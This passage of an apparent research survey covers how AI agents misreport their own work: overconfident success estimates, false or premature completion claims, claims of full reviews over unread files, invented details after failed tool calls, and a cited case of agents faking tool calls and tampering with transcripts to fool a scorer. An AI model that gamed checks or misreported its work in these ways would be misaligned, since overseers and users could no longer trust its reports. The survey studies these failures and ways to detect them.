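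Confidence fell during most runs, but the drop gave little warning of failure because it was about as large in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. The two groups' average confidence levels stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's estimates three quarters of the way through were the closest to its actual success rate, but they were barely better than chance at ranking successful runs above failed ones. Gemini's late estimates did somewhat better.

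Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting agent noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the patch failed. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, as they should, but these differences could be due to chance.

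For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by nearly the same amount on both, so searching for bugs made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Platt scaling of its ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, which also more than doubled the cost of each estimate. Recalibration was clearly better at correcting the average, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated estimates would still be of little use for choosing which patches to review.

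*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to, which may be one cause of overconfidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini judge each other's patches, and both were still overconfident.

### Newer models

Those three models date from late 2025. In tests of newer ones, the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model.

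Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked coding agents to rate their own work from 0 to 100 after rebuilding a program from its compiled version, then compared the ratings with results on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, in several cases giving scores in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. In one especially bad pair of runs, however, both of these newer models rated their work at around 70 when the true scores were 7 and 14.5. The ratings are estimates of the share of tests passed, not the chance of success, and they come from small preliminary experiments.

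In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Sánchez had agents answer 41 financial questions, three times each, from a folder of documents. When the folder included irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence in these answers was 98, but only 81% were correct. Claude Fable 5 was closer, with an average confidence of 94 and 89% correct. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of formatting, such as how a date was written, so both models may be better calibrated than this. A supervisor would still learn little from GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence, because it was almost always near the top of the scale.

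Small models overestimate their chances of success more than large ones do. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two models with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. A confidence threshold set for one model therefore shouldn't be used for another.

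Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found better ranking when they tested the confidence that agents stated at the end of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated everyday apps. AUROC was 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, well above the 0.51–0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured after a run. The improvement may not all come from newer models, because the tasks also differed and each agent judged its own run, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent.

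### When confidence becomes informative

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, most of which involved searching the web for obscure facts. Halfway through a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, and token-level measures did no better. Every measure was still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. Combining five measures in a trained classifier didn't improve the early predictions.

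The researchers attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a line of search that the agent is about to drop has little bearing on the final answer. After the last switch, the link between confidence and the outcome grew steadily stronger.

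An agent that has edited files or changed a database can't switch direction as freely. The results from command-line tasks are consistent with this explanation: halfway through, the AUROC was already between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, and path switching was less common. The hotel agent is more like the command-line agents than like the web searchers, although the researchers didn't test customer-service agents.

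Stated confidence was also badly calibrated throughout. It averaged 77% halfway through the research tasks and 65% by the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found that several frontier models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks. A supervisor therefore can't rely on a rise or fall in confidence without past runs of the same agent for comparison.

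### Calibrating from the whole trace

A confidence score based only on the last step can miss trouble earlier in the run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, proposed Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which uses token probabilities from every step. It works as follows:

1. The harness records the logarithm of the probability of each token the agent writes.
2. A program turns these into 48 numbers, or features. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the run and its steps were.
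3. Someone labels a set of past runs as successes or failures.
4. A simple statistical model learns a weight for each feature. For a new run with features x, the confidence is C = σ(w·x + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The model's simplicity matters because labelled runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 examples, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained for the same purpose. One version penalises non-zero weights, so it drops features that don't help. The table compares that version with stated confidence on three sets of questions.

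| | SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA (graduate science) | HLE (expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE, HTC | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, HTC | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

HTC reduced ECE most on HLE, where it improved AUROC least. It probably learned mainly that the agent usually fails on HLE questions. On the other two datasets, it also ranked successes above failures more reliably.

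HTC scores a finished run, and its original tests mostly used older models answering questions rather than agents that change things. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues later tried it on AppWorld, where its AUROC was higher than that of the model's stated confidence for two models and lower for the other two. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC was 0.61 for HTC and 0.70 for stated confidence.

Their own method, XConf, needs no token probabilities and relies on the agent's track record. When the agent finishes a task and states its confidence, the program finds 50 past runs with similar tasks and stated confidence, and computes the fraction that succeeded. It also shows the agent some of this record, including lessons from past failures, and asks for a revised confidence. The final score is the average of the success rate and the revised confidence. On AppWorld, this raised the AUROC for Claude Sonnet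 4.6 from 0.70 to 0.88.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, setting aside the 10% of AppWorld runs with the lowest scores raised the success rate from 80.5% for all runs to 89.2% for the rest. The highest possible figure was 89.4%, so nearly all the runs set aside were failures. However, the past runs need independent grades. When the model graded them itself, the results were worse than with no grades, because it marked its confident failures as successes.

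### Training confidence against the outcome

Another approach is to train the agent to state better numbers in the first place. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on household chores in the ALFWorld simulator:

1. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states its confidence c that the whole task will succeed.
2. It attempts each task six times. Each attempt gets an outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
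3. Every step in an attempt earns a calibration reward of 1 − (c − Y)², so high confidence pays off only if the attempt succeeds.
4. Training compares each step's reward, and each attempt's outcome, with the average for the six attempts, and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

The calibration reward favours honest numbers. If the true chance of success at some point is p, the expected reward is

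1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c = p. With a true chance of 30%, a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.43 on average and a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79.

Hathidara added a small reward for using the right format and another to keep confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. In two of the four versions, the second reward was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is highest when the stated confidence c is 0.5. With this reward, an agent whose chance of success is p does best by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p, or about 19% when p is 6%. That probably explains why these versions ended with an ECE of about 0.115. The other two versions rewarded confidence that differed from the group's average and ended with an ECE of about 0.05.

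Before training, the ECE was 0.42. Most of the fall came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara points out. The agent completed about 20% of its tasks, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts were longer. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Stating a confidence of 0.057 at every step would have scored 0.054.

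The first three steps are a better test, since they come early enough to act on and the length of the attempt can't affect the score. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, so the agent learned something beyond the average. It became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, it did improve at telling such attempts apart during the first few steps.

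The gain on ALFWorld could help a supervisor decide which tasks to assign to a person from the start, but it wouldn't show when a particular attempt has gone wrong. The training didn't reduce the agent's success rate, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the positive results come from small models in simulated text environments.

### When a threshold is good enough to hand over to a person

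A simple handover rule sends a run to a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold. *Last Step Matters* shows that the rule's accuracy depends heavily on when it is applied. In the paper's research tasks, 62% of runs failed. Halfway through, a threshold of 0.9 caught 96% of the failures, but it flagged almost every run, and only 64% of the flagged runs went on to fail. At the end, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of its flags were correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made 95% of the flags correct but caught only 46% of the failures.

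Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting a research agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than having the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence dropped. But the hotel agent's last step comes after it has cancelled the booking and sent the money. Its confidence threshold has to apply before the first irreversible call, when there is much weaker evidence that stated confidence is reliable. To work around this, the agent could draft the cancellation, refund and message, then state its confidence before the harness carries any of them out.

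Whether calibration matters depends on how the company chooses the threshold. If its staff can review 50 runs a day, they can take the 50 with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking matters. If the company wants to weigh the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake, it needs real probabilities. Suppose a mistake costs $300 on average and a review costs $15. Review is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × $300 > $15

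or when the chance of success p is below 95%. An agent like GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test, which states 98% and is right about 81% of the time, would skip review in cases where the average loss is $57.

To set the threshold, the company needs runs of the same agent on the same kind of task, with independently checked outcomes. Picking the threshold that looks best on those runs is risky because it may have done well by luck. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses *Learn-Then-Test*, a method that assumes each candidate threshold lets through too many errors and accepts one only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. For a single threshold chosen in advance, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted runs are wrong requires at least 59 accepted runs with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing several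 thresholds or allowing for some errors requires more runs.

This guarantee holds only while the agent and its tasks stay the same. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several rules on a medical question-answering model that kept learning as it worked. A fixed threshold let through errors at a rate of 24% and exceeded a 20% limit in all 20 repetitions. The threshold was the same whatever the limit, so this doesn't show that a carefully chosen one would have failed. A rule that kept adjusting to new outcomes never exceeded any tested limit.

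A company can detect such changes only if it keeps checking outcomes, including those of a random sample of the runs above the threshold.

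## Progress reports and claims of success

Unlike a confidence estimate, which is a forecast, a progress report describes something that has already happened, so a supervisor can check it against the trace or the world state. These reports matter even when nobody reads them, because in many harnesses a signal from the model determines whether the run continues. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, looked at 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 normally stop on such a signal. In some of these, the model signals that it has finished by writing an agreed phrase or calling a special tool. Others, including Anthropic's Agent SDK, stop when the model replies without calling a tool. In three frameworks, the harness's own code determines when to stop, for instance by counting turns. The documentation of the remaining framework doesn't make clear which method it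 uses.

Like the Agent SDK's "success" label, the status recorded for such a stop can be misleading. OpenHands, a coding agent, marks a run "finished" whenever the model replies with text alone, so an agent that stops to write that it can't go on gets the same status as one that has done the job. The OpenHands code defines "finished" as having completed the task, and has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

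In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the agent had to raise a customer's mobile data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The model called the "done" tool although the measured speed was 27.5, and the harness ended the run.

### Stage labels checked against the environment

To measure how often models misjudge where they are in a task, Wang and colleagues used the telecom part of τ²-bench, where agents help simulated customers with phone problems. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels:

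- NEEDS_INFO: the agent is still gathering information.
- READY: the agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet.
- POST_OBS: something has changed, but the task isn't finished.
- COMPLETED: nothing remains to be done.

The hotel agent should use POST_OBS between cancelling Porto and issuing the refund.

A program determines the correct label for each message before it reads the model's label. It replays the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checks the resulting state. If the environment is unchanged, the program accepts either of the first two labels, since both fit. It counts a task as completed once the benchmark's conditions hold. In 20 of the 114 tasks, the agent must also have transferred the customer to a human.

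Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks mostly did not follow the instruction to label their messages, labelling at most 10% of them. The other seven labelled at least 93%. The table shows how often five of those seven gave the correct label.

| Correct labels | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
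| GPT-5.6 Sol (corrected) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (corrected) | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The correction addressed a formatting problem. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a structured data format, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about a third of its replies. The original program rejected labels inside that wrapper, so Astra scored 0.0% at every stage. The researchers then removed the wrapper and applied the same rules to what was inside. The corrected figures better reflect what the models reported, but a harness with an equally strict program would have received no usable label from Astra.

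The older models' mid-task errors mostly understate how far the agent has got, which is dangerous. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task labels named a stage before any action. A hotel agent with this fault would still report READY after cancelling the Porto booking, and a supervisor who trusted the label would think that stopping the run then would leave both bookings intact. Most of the other wrong labels marked the task as complete too early.

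More frequent reports wouldn't fix this, because the errors repeat. In 67% of the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 runs with at least two mid-task messages, every one of those messages had the wrong label. Accuracy also fell as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 30.5% of messages in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch and 5.1% in the last fifth.

Newer models tend to err after completing a task rather than midway through it. Claude Opus 5, which ran a slightly smaller set of tasks, was right 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% after completion, much like Gemini. When Opus 5, Gemini or Astra used a wrong label after completion, it was always for an earlier stage. This is the safer mistake, since it takes up some of a supervisor's time but doesn't hide unfinished work.

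Some of this delay may not be a mistake. Outside the transfer tasks, Astra never used COMPLETED until the customer had written something like "it works now" (0 of 42 messages). The replay can read the state of the customer's simulated phone directly, but the agent has to rely on what the customer tells it, so waiting for confirmation would be sensible. However, the researchers found these confirmations by matching keywords, and they don't claim that caution explains the result.

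### Missing reports and misleading contexts

Ordinary conversations contain few mid-task messages, so Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a scripted test. They wrote 12 short storylines about scheduling and customer support, stopped each conversation at chosen points, and had a model write the next turn. In one, the user wants a meeting moved and the participants told. When the meeting has been moved but the participants haven't been told, the model should report that work is under way.

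Six of the seven models in the main comparison gave correct reports more often at the end of a task than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-35B, which reported correctly 98% of the time at the end and between 1% and 22% of the time at the three earlier points. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference and was correct only about half the time, even at the end.

The models rarely gave a wrong label. When they failed to report correctly, they had usually left the label out or made the next tool call instead of reporting. Telling them which stage they were in barely helped, and for the six models with a clear gap, it closed at most about a sixth of that gap. So the models mainly had trouble delivering the report, not working out what it should contain. A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced missing labels from 25% to 17% at the points where the model could act,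 but models still made a tool call in place of the report about half the time.

Asking the model separately which stage it has reached can fill in a missing report, but it can't verify an existing one. Models answered this question every time and were right in 98% of cases. However, the correct answer was always "needs information", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. When models had already claimed completion too early, all 820 follow-up questions produced the same false claim.

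The context can also produce false claims. A further experiment tested nine models on two versions of a task, both with the first step done and the second not done. In the normal version, the agent had a tool for the second step and was responsible for it. In the altered version, the researchers removed the tool and added a note that another system would handle the step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% of responses in the normal version to 64.4% in the altered one.

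That experiment changed two things at once, but each one raised false completion when varied separately. A model may well use COMPLETED to mean that it has nothing left to do, which would be true but could still mislead the supervisor. If the hotel agent passes the refund to a billing system and reports completion, the customer may be waiting for money that nobody has sent. Asking for two labels, one for the agent's own work and one for the customer's request, would at least remove the ambiguity.

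Eight models also worked through the storylines under different stopping rules. When the harness ended a run as soon as a label was missing, 40.8% of tasks succeeded. Missing labels ended 22.7% of the runs, and premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. When the harness instead returned control to the user whenever the model made no tool call, 53.8% succeeded, but 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

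Under a third rule, the harness tracked the state of the task and sent the agent a message to continue until both steps were done. Success rose to 81.1% when the message also allowed the agent to use default values for missing details, but was 40.8% without this permission, the same as under the first rule. The wording of this message therefore mattered at least as much as what controlled when the run stopped.

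### Claims about work that never happened

The closing message of a long run covers much more than a stage label, and it can describe work that never took place. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "overclaiming" for cases where an agent reports work that its own trace shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. A supervisor needs only the agent's words and the harness's record to detect this, and doesn't have to judge the quality of the work.

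OverclaimBench has five tasks, each with a folder of files to review. Depending on the task, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vets a collection of mathematical proofs, audits a billing service for security problems, reviews the configuration of a computing system, or decides whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files fit in each model's context window, and every tool works. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and include a request to explain how it scoped its review.

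Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That left 1,140 runs. The proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line programs, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

To find out which files an agent looked at, a program lists the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A file counts as touched if any of those lines appears in the output of a tool called by the agent or one of its subagents. Seeing the file's name isn't enough. But if a keyword search returns just one of these lines from a 500-line file, the whole file counts as touched, and the agent isn't penalized for the 499 lines it never saw.

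That makes the test lenient. Only 19.3% of runs read all the listed lines, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of those lines.

Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared each of those agents' reports with the list of untouched files. It classified 409 reports as ones where the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, 213 where it didn't mention the gap, and 152 where it admitted the gap. The first two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

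| | Touched every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: left it out | Incomplete: claimed full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
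| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 looks unusually honest in the final column, but it didn't mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. A monitor that searches only for false statements would miss most of these omissions. The prompt had asked about scope, so a report that left out the gap failed to answer the question, even if an agent needn't normally list every file it had good reason to skip.

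The rates shouldn't be carried over to other kinds of work. The researchers made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage.

### Missed defects, subagents and stored reports

Each task contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Unread lines explain most of this difference. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen every line needed to recognise them, but only 1.8% otherwise.

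Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects (76.8%), but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest. Agents that touched every file still missed a third of the defects, so even a truthful claim of full coverage is weak assurance.

Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times on long reviews, requiring delegation to subagents in half the runs and forbidding it in the rest. Agents were more likely to touch every file when they had to delegate. But when delegated reviews were incomplete, 50.3% of the reports claimed full coverage. Including reports that didn't mention the gap, between 83% and 100% were misleading, depending on the model. This misleading rate was higher with delegation than without it for the Claude models, and close to 100% either way for the GPT models.

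Delegation also changes which reviews stay incomplete, so the rise for the Claude models doesn't prove that subagents make reporting less honest. They plausibly could, if the main agent has only a subagent's summary and the summary leaves out what the subagent skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

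False reports can also carry over into later runs if the harness stores them. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), models from 2025 controlled a simulated household robot. After each task, the model recorded whether it had succeeded, and it could look up these records in later tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 always recorded a success, although the simulator showed that it had failed about a quarter of its attempts to swap two objects. The records usually saved some tool calls, but their effect on success was mixed, and the researchers suspect this was partly because some were wrongly labelled. A harness can avoid the problem with any model by storing only outcomes that something other than the agent has confirmed.

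### Reports after a visible failure

The tools in OverclaimBench worked, but in other cases a tool returns an explicit error that the agent has to report to the user. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of mostly synthetic traces for testing monitors, includes an agent that looks up the addresses of hotels in Miami. One lookup fails and returns no address, but the agent tells the user that it has retrieved all the addresses and gives a street number for the missing one.

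That message contains two mistakes that need different checks. It claims that every lookup worked, but the harness recorded an error, so a simple program could catch the false claim. The invented address doesn't conflict with anything in the record, so a monitor has to search the tool outputs for it, as Kaynar and colleagues' monitor does.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures two kinds of error in models' replies. In each of its 100 tasks, a necessary tool has already failed: a web page won't load, an attachment is missing, a program crashes, the system denies access, or the data is out of date. The model sees the request and the failed result, then writes one reply. Human annotators marked a reply as a false success if it claimed that the failed action had worked, and as containing fabricated detail if it gave specifics that the model couldn't have seen.

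Six models answered under three sets of instructions. The baseline asked only for an accurate and helpful reply. The second version also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose the limitation. The third, called an evidence contract, required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Share of replies | Baseline | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
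|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The baseline figure averages very different situations. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false success was 85% when the user insisted on a choice between given answers, and also high when the prompt pressed the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero when the request was neutral, was urgent, or mentioned an expected answer. These models could evidently report a failure correctly, and mostly did unless the user pushed for something else. Each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks, so the wording may not account for all of the difference.

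Longer runs may be harder, since agents that worked through whole tasks in Kaynar and colleagues' study sometimes gave wrong or unsupported answers even after an explicit error.

A plain instruction to be transparent helped some models far more than others. False success fell from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the evidence contract, no model was above 2%. If the hotel agent's refund call timed out, a report in this format might read:

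- Status: refund not confirmed.
- Evidence: the payment processor timed out.
- Limitation: the money may or may not have been sent.
- Next action: look for a refund on booking 7714 before trying again.

The format also helps a supervisor, because a program can compare the evidence field with the harness's record.

The study included no tasks in which the tool worked, so it didn't test whether the contract also makes agents doubt real successes. The annotators could often tell from the format which instructions a model had received, and the study reports no check on whether different annotators would have agreed. The contract also changed the wording and the layout together, so it isn't clear which of its parts caused the effect.

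### How often it happens in ordinary use

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. A model searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did, and a second pass removed cases that the log didn't support. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work. Typically it said that a feature worked or that tests had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise.

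The percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,600 episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions, though a single session can contain several. The true number of false reports must be higher, because the method finds only those that a developer noticed and mentioned, and misses the unnoticed ones, which do the most damage.

Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.4% with agents inside code editors. Its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes per message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. Command-line sessions also became more frequent, which may explain some of the growth in share. Within each group, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

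Developers have started to test for false completion claims themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 both score such claims. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Fable 5 card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

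Despite that apparently large improvement, Fable 5 claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. The two tests measure different things, and a model that describes its code honestly may still overstate how much it has read. A buyer comparing models on this point should ask which kind of report a developer tested.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give a separate figure for false claims of completion. Anthropic reports that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

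### Wrong reports and intent to deceive

The other tests in this section count mismatches between an agent's report and a record or environment. They don't establish that the agent lied in the ordinary sense, which would require it to have known that what it reported was false. If an agent writes that it has refunded $240 but the trace contains no refund call, the agent may have mistaken a planned step for a finished one, the harness may have replaced the relevant messages with a summary, or the agent may have had the facts available and misstated them anyway. Tang and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of 48% of the misreports they found.

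Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could be partly to blame, neither of which requires the model to want to mislead anyone. In the first, the people or programs that grade a model's work can't see everything it did, so they reward reports that sound complete and may mark down those that admit a gap. In the second, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports. Training then doesn't distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference shows only when the work becomes long and tedious.

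Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which the company attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so either the remedy was too narrow or there is also another cause.

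Evidence of intent to deceive would be, for example, a model writing in its reasoning that it had skipped some files and would keep quiet about it, or reporting honestly only when it expected someone to check. The closest case Smyth and colleagues cite comes from METR, an independent evaluator, which investigated how OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents expected the scoring system to read their transcripts, and some tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

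Which check a supervisor should choose depends partly on why agents overclaim. If they lose track of what they have read, the harness can give the agent a list of files it has not opened before it writes its report. An agent that wanted to appear thorough could get around OverclaimBench's rule by printing one line from every file. Measuring the share of lines that reached the agent would make thoroughness harder to fake, although an agent that printed every line might not have used them.

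## Independent checks that the task was done

An agent can report its work honestly and still have failed the task. Checks for success differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. The table applies each kind of check to the hotel example.

| Source of evidence | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | Look for wording typical of false claims | A false claim in ordinary wording |
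| Trace | Confirm that the agent called the refund tool and got "ok" | A tool that returned "ok" without paying |
| Test | Run a program, written in advance, that looks for a $240 refund on booking 7714 | Whatever the program doesn't look for, such as a cancelled Lisbon booking |
| World state | Look through the bookings and payments after the run, following up anything odd | Changes in systems that nobody opened |

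A test usually reads the world state too, but someone has decided in advance what it will look at.

### How often agents claim success falsely

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani compared agents' closing messages with the world state, using 9,876 published runs from τ²-bench. Models from eight families served simulated customers, and the benchmark checked the final state of each run. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by their closing messages. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a success phrase, such as "successfully" or "has been", and no failure phrase, such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only failure phrases, and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds or neither.

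| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False success, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failure, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |

About one in ten airline and retail runs ended in a false success, compared with one in 270 telecom runs. The simulated telecom customer can also operate the phone and check whether it works, so they can easily contradict a false claim. This may explain the lower rate, and it would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-6 Astra waited for the customer's confirmation before reporting completion. But Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can run such checks and it had just 15 false successes.

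False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning, but in these runs it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Human reviewers agreed with the automatic label on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failed runs, but the sample left out the ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of the failures. The phrase matching also doesn't test whether the agent's specific claim is false. If the hotel agent cancelled Porto, forgot the refund and wrote "Porto has been cancelled", the run would count as a false success even though the sentence is true. Some of the 616 false successes may be cases like this.

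AppWorld avoids the problem because its agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani used published runs from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them. In the other two, 1,879 failed runs had an explicit status, and the agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them. Of all the runs marked "success", about 71% had failed. Current models are probably much better. Agents falsely reported success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, so a supervisor who checks only difficult tasks would miss many false claims.

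### Why judge models did poorly

The usual way to automate this check is to have another language model, a judge, read the trace and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on about 300 τ²-bench runs. The judges read the traces under several sets of instructions, some with a checklist and some with parts of the trace removed.

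The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved when Advani removed the closing message from the trace. It scored 0.58 with the full trace, and 0.63 with the full trace and the benchmark's description of the correct actions.

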